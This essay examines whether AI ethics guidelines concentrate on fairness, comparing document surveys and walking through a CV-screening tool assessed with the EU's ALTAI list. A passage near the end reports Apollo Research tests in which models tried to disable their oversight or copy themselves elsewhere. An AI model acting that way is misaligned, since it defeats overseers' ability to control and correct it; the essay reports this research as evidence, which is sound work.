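# Why AI Ethics Guidelines Concentrate on Fairness, and Whether Compliance with Them Changes Practice

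## AI ethics guidelines and what makes an approach compliance-based

An AI ethics guideline is a published document in which an organisation says how people should develop or use artificial intelligence (AI), usually as a list of principles and without the force of law. Each principle is a short, general demand, such as to treat people fairly, protect their privacy or be open about how the system works. Governments, companies, universities, professional societies and charities have all issued guidelines, most of them since 2016. They range from a single web page, like the AI principles that Google published in 2018, to dozens of pages with questions for engineers to work through.

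Guidelines of this kind are soft law, meaning norms that guide conduct but that no court enforces. In *AI Ethics Guidelines*, a report for the Council of Europe, Ienca and Vayena (2020) hold that soft law works by persuasion and can influence decisions much as binding rules do. Much of the critics' dispute is about whether AI guidelines have this influence.

When Ienca and Vayena searched for AI ethics guidelines in February 2020, they found 116, compared with 84 in a survey they had published with Anna Jobin five months earlier. The true number was higher, because they could include only documents in the seven languages they read and they left out those from intergovernmental bodies such as the OECD.

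They also left out legislation and official standards. A law, such as the European Union's 2024 AI Act, binds a company whether or not the company agrees with it, and a regulator or court can punish a breach. A technical standard comes from a body such as ISO or the engineers' association IEEE, and it specifies a product or process in enough detail for someone to test against it. Standards are voluntary until a contract or a law refers to them. A guideline normally comes with neither a penalty nor a test, but it can lead to a standard. The IEEE, for example, used an ethics discussion document as the starting point for several standards.

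The same few principles recur across AI ethics guidelines. Transparency means that people can find out when they are dealing with an AI system and how it reached its result. Justice, or fairness, covers equal treatment, non-discrimination and the avoidance of bias. Non-maleficence is the duty not to cause harm. Responsibility means that some person or organisation answers for what the system does. Privacy protects people against the misuse of data about them. Many guidelines also include human control over automated decisions, and some include benefit to society or the environment.

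Non-maleficence, like much of the list, comes from medical ethics. In *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), the American ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed four principles for doctors and medical researchers: respect for the patient's autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence (doing good) and justice. The European Commission's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), written by an expert group, adopted all four and added explicability, which roughly means that people can understand a system and hold someone accountable for it. The final version no longer listed beneficence separately.

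For Beauchamp and Childress, each principle holds unless a weightier one overrides it in the case at hand, and deciding which is weightier takes judgement. But a hospital or company can turn any principle into a rule and check that staff have followed it. Business ethics has called this approach "compliance-based" since the 1990s.

### Compliance and integrity in business ethics

Lynn Sharp Paine, a professor at Harvard Business School, distinguished compliance from integrity in a 1994 article, *Managing for Organizational Integrity*. American companies were then rushing to build ethics programmes, partly because federal sentencing guidelines of 1991 promised lower fines to convicted firms that had one. Paine argued that most of these programmes aimed only to keep the company out of legal trouble, and contrasted them with programmes based on integrity. Fürst (2025), in *Toward Strategically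 Managing for Organizational Integrity*, credits Paine as the first scholar in business ethics to treat compliance and integrity as separate, though interdependent, ideas.

| | Compliance-based programme | Integrity-based programme |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Prevent unlawful conduct | Enable responsible conduct |
| Standards | Law and other rules from outside | Values the company has chosen, as well as the law |
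| Leadership | Lawyers | Managers, with help from lawyers and others |
| Methods | Training in the rules, less discretion, audits, penalties | Audits and penalties too, but also leadership by example and changes to how the company makes decisions |
| View of people | Individuals who act on material self-interest | Social beings who also respond to ideals and to colleagues |

One of Paine's cases illustrates the difference. In 1992 customers and the attorneys general of more than 40 American states accused the car-repair centres of Sears, a department-store chain, of selling people repairs they did not need. Management had raised the mechanics' work quotas and put the staff who advised customers on commission, though nobody at the top had ordered a fraud. A rule against overselling, backed by training and a penalty, would have left the quotas unchanged. Paine holds that managers who fail to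 build systems that support ethical conduct share the blame with the people who commit the misdeeds.

Calderón, Piñero and Redín (2018), in *Can compliance restart integrity*, quote that same judgement in presenting the compliance side's case for tighter controls and stronger boards. So the two camps agree on a good deal, but they disagree about whether controls are enough. Supporters of compliance point to the errors that standard procedures and outside experts can prevent. Supporters of integrity answer that no control system catches everything, and that people who want to get round a rule usually can. Calderón and colleagues conclude that a company needs both compliance and integrity, along with the practical judgement to combine them.

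Weaver and Treviño (1999), in *Compliance and Values Oriented Ethics Programs*, surveyed employees at a large financial services company about its ethics programme. Seeing the programme as a way to affirm ethical values was associated with all seven outcomes reported in the abstract, while seeing it as oriented to compliance was associated with four. The perceived values orientation also made the larger separate contribution. This is one survey at one company, though, and employees who already think well of their employer may describe its ethics programme more favourably.

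It can be hard to tell from outside whether a company's programme is based on compliance or integrity, because both kinds include an officer and some form of training. Fürst's comparison lists a code of conduct, a compliance officer, a whistleblower system and a training programme under compliance, and an integrity officer, attention from the board and awareness training under integrity.

An approach to AI ethics is compliance-based if it works by setting rules and checking that they are followed, whoever wrote them. Fürst associates compliance mainly with standards that outsiders write, and integrity with standards that a company sets for itself. By that measure, a technology company with its own AI principles has an integrity-based programme. But if the company turns those principles into requirements, checks each one and files the result, it is treating them exactly as it would treat a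 regulation, and its approach is compliance-based.

Morar, Nystrom and Kay, in *Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads*, argue that technology companies lean towards compliance even in their choice of words. The companies' ethics documents contain what they call compliance vocabulary, meaning phrases that shift responsibility for ethics from the company to someone or something else. Google promised to respect "legal norms in the countries where we operate". Microsoft, in its advice to developers of conversational software, made the bots responsible for avoiding controversial subjects. Morar and colleagues give examples but no counts, so they show that such wording exists in prominent documents but not how common it is.

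### A CV-screening tool, from principle to sign-off

Suppose a company is building a tool that reads job applications and ranks the applicants for a recruiter. The documents the company works from are real.

It begins with the best-known European guideline. In June 2018 the European Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose 52 members came from universities, industry and civil society. The group published a draft that December, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust, and has to meet seven requirements:

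- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

On fairness, the experts tell developers to avoid unfair bias, make systems accessible to people with disabilities, and involve the people concerned throughout the system's life. The guidance on data is a little more specific. PANELFIT's *Ethical principles*, part of a European project's guidance on data protection and ethics, warns that datasets may contain historic bias and advises removing identifiable, discriminatory bias at the collection stage where possible.

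That warning fits a CV tool well. If the company trains its model on ten years of its own hiring decisions, and its managers seldom hired women as engineers, the model will probably learn to rank women lower. The requirement alerts the team to this danger, but nobody has checked for it yet, and the team has no list of groups to compare and no figure for the largest acceptable difference between them.

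The 2019 guidelines contained a trial version of the assessment list, which organisations tested in the second half of that year. The European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) reports that there were over 350 participants and dates the revised list to 17 July 2020. After the trial, the experts shortened the list, cut overlapping questions and separated legal obligations more clearly from recommendations.

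ALTAI is a questionnaire with a section for each requirement. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *How to complete ALTAI* recommends filling it in as a mixed group of developers, data scientists, procurement officers, lawyers, managers and the front-line staff who will use the system. For the CV tool, a recruiter would work through the questions with the person who trained the model, which would be a real gain if it happened.

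On fairness, the group has to state whether it has a strategy or a set of procedures to avoid unfair bias in the input data and the design of the algorithm. It also has to state whether it has considered how diverse and representative the people in the data are, and whether somebody who notices bias can report it, and to whom. Finally, it has to state whether it considered other definitions of fairness before choosing one, and whether it has metrics to test the chosen definition.

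Most of these questions begin "Did you" and are about what the team has done. A team that deleted names and photographs from the CVs and wrote a procedure for doing so can truthfully answer yes to the question about procedures, but the model may still mark down applicants who went to a women's college or spent two years at home with a child. The question about metrics comes closest to detecting this problem, since a team can honestly answer yes only if it has some way of measuring the tool's results. But ALTAI sets no pass mark, so the team can answer yes whatever the measurements showed.

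An official guideline could include a test, or at least require the team to set its own. *Fairness*, guidance from the Australian government's Digital Transformation Agency, tells teams to pick metrics that match their chosen definition of fairness, set measurable acceptance criteria and plan for monitoring afterwards. A team that follows it can tell if it has failed its own test, although it also decides how hard the test will be.

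Guidance can also move in the other direction, towards box-ticking. PANELFIT's *Resolving biases* contains the European question about strategies and procedures reworded as a statement, with a box for the organisation in charge of the data to tick if it is true. On the same page, it advises against deploying a model at all if its unfair biases prove impossible to remove, a requirement on the result that is much harder to meet than a requirement to have a procedure.

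When the team has finished, the ALTAI software produces the record, which consists of a chart of how well the system meets each of the seven requirements and recommendations based on particular answers. The team provides the ratings itself, and the High-Level Expert Group on AI does not guarantee that a system assessed in this way meets the requirements. The results are confidential to the organisation, so applicants will not see them. *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, also invites the organisation to choose the relevant elements of the list and add others as it sees fit.

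The section on accountability does address outside scrutiny. In the wording reproduced by Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the team has to answer whether it ensured that independent third parties can audit the system, but not whether any have done so.

The company added the last step, sign-off, itself. In 2019 the expert group recommended that both operational staff and management take part in applying the list, but it left the details to each organisation. In this company, the head of product signs. Before signing, the head of product can check that every question has an answer, that each recommendation is assigned to a named person, and that the lawyers have read the file. The head of product can find out whether the tool ranks equally qualified men and women alike only if a team member has measured this and attached the figures. The signature also does not establish that the tool is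 lawful, since the expert group stated in 2019 that compliance with its list is not evidence of compliance with the law.

The signature is still useful if rejected applicants complain a year later, because an investigator can find out who approved the tool and what that person had read.

An approach is compliance-based when a completed form is enough to end the discussion. The same list could serve an integrity-based approach without any change to its questions, and the experts seem to have hoped for that. They describe ALTAI as a way to raise awareness, involve the people affected and find out whether suitable processes exist. In a company that used it this way, the recruiter might point out that carers often have gaps in their CVs, the data scientist might test how the model treats such gaps, and the head of product might postpone the launch without losing a bonus over it.

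### Two claims about guidelines

Critics of AI ethics guidelines make two claims that people often confuse. The first is that guidelines concentrate on fairness and neglect other harms. If that is right, the company in the example will end up with extensive documentation on bias and very little on the electricity its model consumes or the workers who label its data. Researchers can test this claim by reading and counting documents, but they first have to define concentration, because a theme that nearly every guideline mentions may still get only a paragraph in each.

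The other claim is that compliance with a guideline does not change what is done by practitioners, the people who design, build, test or manage AI systems. Counting documents cannot test this claim, because a guideline that covers every harm evenly might go unread, and a company might follow an uneven one so closely that its CV tool becomes fairer while the tool's other harms go unexamined. A researcher would need to compare the tool that the company released with the one it would have released without a guideline. The signed record does not help with this comparison, because the company would have the same record whether or not anyone had changed the tool.

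## What surveys of guideline documents have counted

The evidence that AI ethics guidelines concentrate on fairness comes from surveys. Researchers collect guidelines, record which principles each one contains, and rank the principles by how many documents mention them. Several teams have done this since 2019, with samples of 22 to 200 documents. They found much the same principles near the top but in different orders, partly because they grouped ideas differently when counting.

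### How a document survey works

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) surveyed 84 documents and described each step. Later surveys usually compare their results with those of this survey.

The documents were hard to find because scholarly databases do not index guidelines, and some exist only as a page on a company's website. The team started with four web pages that collect links to AI ethics documents, which gave them 27 usable ones. They then searched Google for six phrases, such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", after logging out and deleting their cookies to reduce the influence of their search history. They worked through the first 200 results for each phrase and found 28 more documents. Reading these documents and their reference lists led to another 17. The team found the last 12 by watching for new publications until 23 April 2019.

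To be included, a document had to be in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, come from an institution, refer to AI or something closely related in its title or description, and express a moral preference for some course of action. The documents that met this broad definition of a guideline included Google's short list of principles, a House of Lords committee report, an American Medical Association policy and a long research report on malicious uses of AI.

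The researchers then coded the documents, which means they assigned passages of text to categories so that they could count them. One researcher labeled every relevant passage in all the documents, making up the labels along the way. This produced 3,457 labels, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers used the ethics literature to sort the labels into thirteen categories, then merged two of the categories with others because their meanings were so close, which left eleven principles.

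The researchers counted a document towards a principle if they found the principle anywhere in it, however often it occurred. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84, and every other principle appeared in fewer than half.

### The main surveys and their results

Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, chose a smaller sample of guidelines that he considered major. He followed the first 25 results of searches in Google and five scholarly databases, then checked for gaps against a public inventory kept by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch. He left out documents more than five years old and most that dealt with a single country, so the House of Lords report is not in his sample. He also left out most company policies, but kept the lists from Google, Microsoft,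 DeepMind, OpenAI and IBM because media coverage had made them well known.

Hagendorff checked a final set of 22 documents for 22 issues. He used a stricter rule than Jobin and colleagues, counting an issue only if a document discussed it explicitly in at least one paragraph, unless the document was so short that it consisted of brief mentions. Privacy and fairness were the most common issues, with 18 documents each, followed by accountability with 17.

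Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard University published *Principled Artificial Intelligence* in the same year. They selected 36 prominent documents and sorted their contents into eight themes. According to the results reproduced in *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2024), fairness and non-discrimination appeared in every document, privacy and accountability each appeared in 97%, and transparency and explainability appeared in 94%, only two documents fewer than fairness.

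Corrêa and colleagues' own survey is much larger. They combined AlgorithmWatch's inventory of 167 documents with a second collection of 90, removed the duplicates and searched the web for more. The resulting 200 documents came from 37 countries. Ten researchers each read a share, and then one of them reviewed the whole sample to apply the same criteria throughout. The team identified 17 principles. Transparency was the most common, followed by a group of principles about reliability and security, and then justice.

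Fairness ranked lower in *An exploratory qualitative analysis of AI ethics guidelines* (Franzke, 2022), which surveyed 70 documents that universities, non-governmental organisations and companies published between 2017 and 2020. These documents invoked transparency, privacy and security most often.

| Survey | Documents | How the researchers chose them | Most frequent principles | Place of fairness |
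|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | Link collections, Google, reference lists; five languages | Transparency 73 (87%), justice and fairness 68 (81%), non-maleficence 60 (71%), responsibility 60 (71%), privacy 47 (56%) | Second |
| Hagendorff | 22 | Major guidelines in English, from searches and an inventory | Privacy 18 (82%), fairness 18 (82%), accountability 17 (77%), transparency 16 (73%), safety 16 (73%), common good 16 (73%) | Joint first |
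| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | Prominent documents | Fairness 100%, privacy 97%, accountability 97%, transparency 94%, safety 81% | First |
| Franzke | 70 | Universities, non-governmental organisations and companies, 2017 to 2020 | Transparency, privacy, security | Outside the top three |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | Two inventories and web searches | Transparency 82.5%, reliability and security 78%, justice 75.5% | Third |

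Fairness is one of about five principles that most guidelines mention, and transparency ranks above it in several surveys. The guidelines concentrate on this group as a whole, so saying that they concentrate on fairness overstates these figures.

Fairness's place in that group is fairly secure, though. Rudschies, Schneider and Simon (2021), in *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, compared the reviews available at the time and found that justice and fairness was the only principle identified as a core principle in all of them. Franzke's result, published a year later, fits less well, but fairness could rank fourth or lower across 70 documents and still appear in many of them.

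*The Ethics of AI Business Practices* (Attard-Frost, De los Ríos and Walters, 2022) examined 47 guidelines to find out how far they deal with the ethics of business decisions. It organised the material under fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency, four headings chosen in advance. Researchers can learn a good deal about those four topics this way, but they cannot find out whether another topic is more common, so the review does not help with the ranking.

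### How far the surveys confirm one another

The five surveys share many of their documents, so their similar results are weaker evidence than they seem. At least 18 of Hagendorff's 22 documents also appear in Jobin and colleagues' list. Of the other four, one is a draft of an IEEE document that Jobin and colleagues included in two other versions, and three came out after their search ended: the Beijing AI Principles, the OECD's recommendation on AI, and the 2019 report of the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation. Corrêa and colleagues took most of their material from existing inventories, including the one that Hagendorff had used as a check.

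A survey can also count the same organisation more than once. Hagendorff's sample contains four annual reports from AI Now and two versions of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*. These make up six of his 22 documents, so more than a quarter of the sample reflects the priorities of two organisations.

Later accounts of these surveys sometimes differ from the originals. Corrêa and colleagues' preprint describes Hagendorff's sample as 21 documents and puts accountability, privacy and justice at 77% each and transparency at 68%. Hagendorff's published table has 22 documents, with privacy and fairness at 82%, accountability at 77% and transparency at 73%. No count out of 21 gives 77%, since 16 would be 76% and 17 would be 81%. But 17 out of 22 does, so the preprint's numbers may come from an earlier draft. The preprint also lists the OECD's recommendation among the documents that Jobin and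 colleagues surveyed, but their list does not include it.

These mistakes are small and do not change which principles appear most often. They matter more when someone uses a gap of a few percentage points to argue that one principle outranks another.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has added less to the ranking than might be expected. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) brings together the earlier reviews of 84, 36, 70, 47 and 200 documents. These add up to 437, but that total counts many guidelines two or three times.

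*Ethics by Configuration* (2026) examines 40,079 configuration files for coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software. Some of these files hold instructions from programmers, and others set permissions or connect the agent to outside tools. In total, 39.4% of the files contained at least one statement related to ethics, and four principles accounted for most of the coverage. These results are evidence of what people tell their software to do, but they can't be used to update a ranking based on published guidelines.

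The rankings mostly reflect documents written several years before chatbots such as ChatGPT came into wide use. Jobin and colleagues stopped collecting in April 2019, and 64.5% of Corrêa and colleagues' documents date from 2017 to 2019.

### How categories make the ranking

Transparency came first in Jobin and colleagues' survey but only joint fourth in Hagendorff's, even though their samples overlap heavily. One reason is that Hagendorff's table splits it into two rows, "transparency, openness", with 16 documents, and "explainability, interpretability", with 10. Jobin and colleagues used a single transparency category, which also includes explainability, explicability, understandability, interpretability, communication, disclosure and showing.

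Merging two categories can raise a count but never lower it, because a document then counts if it contains either one. If the categories appear in *a* and *b* documents out of *N*, the merged category appears in at least the larger of *a* and *b*, and at most the smaller of *a* + *b* and *N*. The exact number depends on how many documents contain both.

In Hagendorff's table, a merged transparency category would include between 16 and 22 documents, because six are not currently counted under transparency. If two of those six discuss explainability, the merged category rises to 18 and ties with privacy and fairness. If three do, transparency ranks first, even though the guidelines themselves have not changed.

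It would be unfair to do this for transparency alone, because Jobin and colleagues' fairness category is broader than Hagendorff's too. Under "justice and fairness" they included:

- justice, fairness, equality, equity and consistency
- the avoidance of bias and of discrimination
- inclusion, diversity, plurality and accessibility
- reversibility, remedy, redress and the possibility of challenging a decision
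- access and distribution

Hagendorff counts fairness in all but four of his 22 documents. He has separate rows for "solidarity, inclusion, social cohesion", with 11 documents, and for diversity in the field of AI, with 7. If he had merged inclusion and diversity into fairness, its total would have been from 18 to 22. At 22, it would have appeared in every document, as it did for Fjeld and colleagues. Their result is partly due to this kind of merging, because each of their themes combines several narrower principles and a document counts towards the theme if it contains any of them.

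With both merges, either transparency or fairness could lead Hagendorff's table.

One can also do the reverse and split a broad category. Many people would not think of remedy and redress as fairness. A right to complain about the CV-screening tool, for instance, could just as well come under responsibility, since it concerns who has to answer for a mistake. Access to data, which some of the documents recommend for companies and researchers, has even less to do with whether the tool treats men and women alike.

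Jobin and colleagues do not give separate totals for the labels within a category, but their citations allow a rough estimate. In discussing justice and fairness, they cite 64 different documents, close to the 68 in their table. They cite 40 of these for fairness, bias, discrimination or equality, and the other 24 only for topics such as diversity, redress, access, the labour market or ways of putting justice into practice.

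If 40 were the full number, fairness in this narrower sense would appear in 48% of the documents and fall from second place to sixth, behind privacy and just behind beneficence. But the citations were not meant as a count and may be incomplete, so 40 is a minimum. Splitting transparency or non-maleficence in the same way would lower their counts too. The estimate does show that fairness's high rank in the best-known survey depends largely on how broad the category is.

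Jobin and colleagues report that references to avoiding harm in guidelines mostly concern discrimination, violations of privacy or bodily injury. A warning about discrimination can therefore add to the count for non-maleficence, even though its subject is fairness.

Corrêa and colleagues used different categories again. They separated "diversity/inclusion/pluralism/accessibility" from "justice/equity/fairness/non-discrimination", though they noted that the two are strongly tied. They grouped transparency with explainability and auditability. They found transparency in 165 documents and justice in 151, leaving 49 without justice. If at least 15 of those 49 mention diversity or inclusion, merging the two categories would put fairness in first place.

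Security's second place in that survey also depends on a merged category, "reliability/safety/security/trustworthiness". Jobin and colleagues counted safety and security under non-maleficence. They counted trust separately and found it in only 28 documents.

Corrêa and colleagues report that their first list had separate entries for accessibility, inclusion and auditability, which they combined with related principles after they had begun reading. They added a new category only if it occurred more than ten times and would not fit into an existing one without changing that category's definition. These rules are sensible, but another team could apply them to the same documents and end up with a different list. Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that defining the categories was subjective.

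Privacy appears in 56% of the documents in Jobin and colleagues' survey and 82% of those in Hagendorff's. It is a narrow category in both, so the difference probably comes from the choice of documents rather than the breadth of the category. Hagendorff looked for guidelines that tried to cover AI ethics comprehensively, and such guidelines are likely to include privacy. Jobin and colleagues also accepted documents on narrower subjects, such as a white paper on discrimination in machine learning and a statement on radiology.

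### What a mention leaves out

Counting the documents that mention a principle does not measure how much they emphasize it. The shortest document in Hagendorff's sample is Microsoft's list of principles, at 75 words, and the longest is an edition of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, at more than 108,000. A principle that takes up one line of Microsoft's list counts the same as one to which the IEEE devotes many pages. Hagendorff requires a full paragraph on a principle before counting it, which excludes passing references in the long documents, but he exempts the short lists from this rule.

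*Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) counts every mention of seven principles in the European Union's ethics guidelines and its AI Act, which is one way to measure emphasis. Transparency came first with 127 mentions, ahead of privacy with 112, accountability with 98 and fairness with 86. Fairness had about 15% of all the mentions.

Counting mentions comes closer to what critics mean by concentration, and the result does not support the idea that fairness crowds out all other principles. But the sample is only two texts, and one of them is a law. Drafters of laws repeat terms for precision, so how often a statute uses "transparency" is a poor guide to how much they care about it. Counting mentions also gives more weight to the topics covered in the longest document. A better measure might combine the share of each document given to a principle with the number of concrete demands made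 under it, but this would take far more reading.

Guidelines can also use the same word but require different things. Corrêa and colleagues point to a policy paper from the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, that connects fairness with AI providing social and economic opportunities for everyone. A set of principles from New Zealand defines it as AI systems not causing unjust harm. Under the Internet Society's version, the CV tool should open jobs to people who used to be shut out, while under the New Zealand version it should not wrongly reject anyone. A company could satisfy the New Zealand principle without doing anything about the other, but a survey would still record one mention of fairness for each document.

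Guidelines also vary in how much detail they give about discrimination. The Toronto Declaration, by the human rights organisations Access Now and Amnesty International, explains at length what discrimination means in international law. According to Corrêa and colleagues, most other documents only name the concept and leave readers to decide which kinds of unequal treatment are forbidden.

Jobin and colleagues found similar variety in the remedies proposed by documents that all endorse "fairness". Some recommend technical standards or tests for bias, and others recommend audits, a right of appeal, a more diverse workforce or action by governments. Some of the recommendations conflict. For example, collecting larger and more varied datasets may reduce bias, but it is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their personal data.

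The transparency count also combines documents that recommend different things. Corrêa and colleagues compare a framework that calls for audits and refers to people's right to know with a guide that says people should be able to "look under the hood" of a system. The guide calls for explanations suited to different audiences but does not mention audits. Both documents count towards transparency, so its lead in the rankings is not a sign of deeper agreement either.

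The samples come mostly from rich countries. The United States and the United Kingdom produced 34 of Jobin and colleagues' 84 documents, or 40%, and the sample contained none from an individual African or South American country. The team accepted documents in five languages, all of them European. Hagendorff included only documents in English and acknowledges that his selection leans towards the West.

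Corrêa and colleagues more than doubled the sample and added Portuguese and Spanish, but the imbalance remained. In the journal version of *Worldwide AI ethics*, 58 of the 200 documents are from the United States, 11 from China and one from all of Africa. India, which the article describes as having a high concentration of AI talent, also has one document (0.5%).

The researchers do not conclude from this that Africans lack interest in the subject. They note that 17 of the African Union's 55 member states had laws on data protection and privacy, and that Mauritius had published a national AI strategy. A search for "artificial intelligence guidelines" in a few European languages is likely to miss a data protection law and will certainly miss a debate held in Swahili or Hindi. The percentages are best read as describing published guidelines from Europe, North America and a few Asian countries.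 Nobody can tell from them whether fairness would rank higher or lower in a sample that represented the rest of the world.

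## What the guidelines leave out, and how emphasis differs by author, region and year

Some subjects rarely appear in AI ethics guidelines. Of the 22 guidelines that Hagendorff compared in 2020, four cover certification of AI products, three cover whistleblower protection, two cover cultural differences in how people should design AI, and two cover the less visible labour and resources that AI requires, such as data labelling, content moderation, energy and raw materials.

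Certification and whistleblower protection are ways of holding a company to its promises. A certificate would mean that an outside body had tested the CV-screening tool. Whistleblower protection would matter if a data scientist found that the tool ranked women lower and a manager told her to leave the figures out of the file.

The low count for hidden costs is surprising, because 16 of the 22 guidelines are counted under "common good, sustainability, well-being". Many guidelines recommend AI as a means to a more sustainable society. According to Hagendorff, only the AI Now Institute's 2019 report noted that making and using AI may work against that goal, through lithium mining, electronic waste, energy use and badly paid labelling work. A survey with a single category for sustainability would not separate guidelines that promote AI as a means to sustainability from those that acknowledge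 its harms.

Hagendorff also lists omissions that are missing from his table. Hardly any guidelines cover automated propaganda, deepfakes or election fraud. None mentions industry funding for university research, and none examines in detail where algorithms decide better or worse than people do. That comparison is basic to judging the CV tool, since the alternative is a recruiter who may also be biased.

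Some of these gaps come from the choice of documents. Hagendorff left out guidelines on robots, for example, and notes that this made robot ethics look neglected. But *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) found similar gaps in a larger set of 112 documents, published between January 2016 and July 2019. It scored each document on 25 topics, giving 0 if the topic was absent, 1 if it was mentioned in passing and 2 if it was developed. The lowest scores went to cultural sensitivity, artificial general intelligence and existential threats, psychological impacts, misinformation, and the effects of AI on relationships between people and between people and robots.

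### Workers, animals, the environment and the option of not building

In *Blind spots in AI ethics*, Hagendorff (2021) extended his criticism of guidelines to AI ethics as a whole, using examples rather than counts. He argued that the neglected subjects are mostly negative externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction.

Data labellers are one group that bears such burdens. They mark objects in images, transcribe recordings and rate search results so that a model can learn from them. Hagendorff put the market for outsourced labelling at $1.7 billion in 2019. Minimum-wage laws typically do not cover these workers. Many do not know what their work is for, so they may unwittingly help build military systems. Hagendorff contrasted their neglect in AI ethics with the attention given to taxi and truck drivers who might lose their jobs.

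AI affects animals in two ways. Researchers who want artificial neural networks to work more like brains draw on experiments with living animals, and some of these experiments involve opening the skull. Farms also use AI to monitor livestock, with cameras that track pigs, microphones that pick up signs of disease in poultry, and sensors that detect lameness in cows. Early detection might spare a cow some pain, but Hagendorff objects that the same systems tighten control over confined animals and distance people from their suffering. He found only one study in AI ethics that mentioned nonhumans.

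In 2021, Hagendorff cited an estimate that large models can cause emissions of around 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and noted that AI companies help oil and gas firms with extraction. He was more sceptical in *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI* (2024), where he used carbon emissions as an example of a concern that the literature repeats without enough context, because an AI system causes lower emissions than a person doing the same task. That comparison is about single tasks, so total emissions can still rise if people use AI for many more of them.

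His most basic complaint in 2021 was that AI ethics deals with how to build a system well but seldom with whether to build it at all. A system can be fair, explainable, private and robust and still serve a harmful purpose. EngageMedia's *A critical view of AI ethics* describes a similar finding by Daniel Greene, Anna Lauren Hoffmann and Luke Stark, who examined seven public statements of principles in 2019. They found that the statements presented building better as the only ethical way forward and never included "not building" as an option.

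Exceptions include the PANELFIT guidance, which advises against deploying a model if its unfair biases cannot be removed, and Google's 2018 principles, which listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons. Google dropped that list in February 2025. But such exceptions concern extreme uses or a defect in a particular model, and they would not lead the company in the CV example to ask whether a machine should rank job applicants at all.

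Hagendorff considered the objection that environmental, animal and business ethics already cover the missing subjects. He answered that AI ethics already discusses autonomous weapons and medical decisions rather than leaving them to military and medical ethics. This is a good answer for an academic field, which can add topics as it grows, but it is weaker for guidelines, because a team with a few hours for an assessment may give each subject less thought if the list gets longer.

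### Artificial general intelligence and machine consciousness

In 2020 Hagendorff thought guidelines had good reason to leave out machine consciousness and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, because he considered both "purely speculative". He wrote that people without technical experience in AI were more likely to fear superintelligence, and that experts generally thought the idea rather absurd. But he conceded that much of the AI community took the danger seriously, and that guidelines could therefore discuss whether to prohibit some lines of research.

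The guidelines also discussed AGI more than he suggested. His own sample included OpenAI's Charter, a set of commitments about developing AGI, and the Asilomar AI Principles, which cover superintelligence and existential risk. In *Worldwide AI ethics*, Corrêa and colleagues found that only three of 200 documents dealt mainly with long-term risks, but about half combined short-term and long-term concerns, a category broad enough to include existential risk, job losses and environmental damage. According to Schiff and colleagues, the documents that discussed AGI mostly presented the threat as uncertain or unrealistic.

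Hagendorff's view, common in 2020, has not held up well. In his 2024 review of research on generative AI, safety was the second most discussed topic, including existential risk, deceptive behaviour and attempts by a model to avoid being shut down. Hagendorff still called such threats "fictitious" and warned that they could distort the assessment of present risks. In December 2024 the evaluation organisation Apollo Research reported tests in which several leading models, when given a reason to do so, tried to disable their oversight or copy themselves elsewhere. The scenarios were artificial, and researchers could not tell from them how often this would happen in ordinary use. But the behaviour is no longer purely speculative, because researchers can now observe and measure it.

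The question of machine consciousness is less settled, because there is no accepted test for it. But it has become a subject of practical research. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began a programme on the possible welfare of AI models in 2025.

### Companies, governments and other authors

Of the 112 documents Schiff and colleagues examined, 54 came from governments and intergovernmental bodies, 26 from the private sector and 32 from what they called NGOs, a group that included universities and professional associations. Government documents covered an average of 16.6 of the 25 topics, NGO documents 15.5 and company documents 12. Company documents were also much shorter, averaging 14 pages, compared with 39 for governments and 46 for NGOs, which may explain part of their narrower coverage. All three groups discussed the topics they did cover in similar depth.

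Governments emphasized unemployment and economic growth more than the other groups did, and NGOs covered accountability, misuse and misinformation more than companies did. Companies ranked bias and fairness high among their own topics, but did not typically cover them more than the other groups did. Fairness therefore probably takes up a larger share of company guidelines mainly because companies leave out more of the other subjects.

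About three-quarters of the company documents came from a single organisation or a small closed group, while about half of the government documents involved many contributors, workshops or public comment. Documents with less participation covered fewer topics, though Schiff and colleagues treat this correlation as inconclusive.

Rudschies and colleagues made a similar comparison with 40 documents from 2016 to 2019. They reported percentages, which correspond to the following numbers of documents:

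| Principle | Public bodies (14) | Experts (14) | Companies (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination and fairness | 13 | 11 | 9 |
| Privacy | 12 | 13 | 10 |
| Explainability | 13 | 12 | 6 |
| Accountability | 11 | 12 | 7 |
| Freedom | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Democracy and rule of law | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Being able to contest a decision | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Sustainability | 8 | 5 | 2 |

With groups this small, the differences on fairness mean little. If two more companies had mentioned it, they would have been level with public bodies. The differences on freedom, democracy and contesting a decision are too large to explain by group size. Five companies did endorse human rights in general, which include freedom, so the zero partly reflects how the researchers counted. But companies also named privacy separately, even though it is a human right too.

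The row on contesting a decision matters most to someone the CV tool rejected. Three-quarters of the company guidelines promise fair treatment, but only one in twelve gives that person a way to challenge the result.

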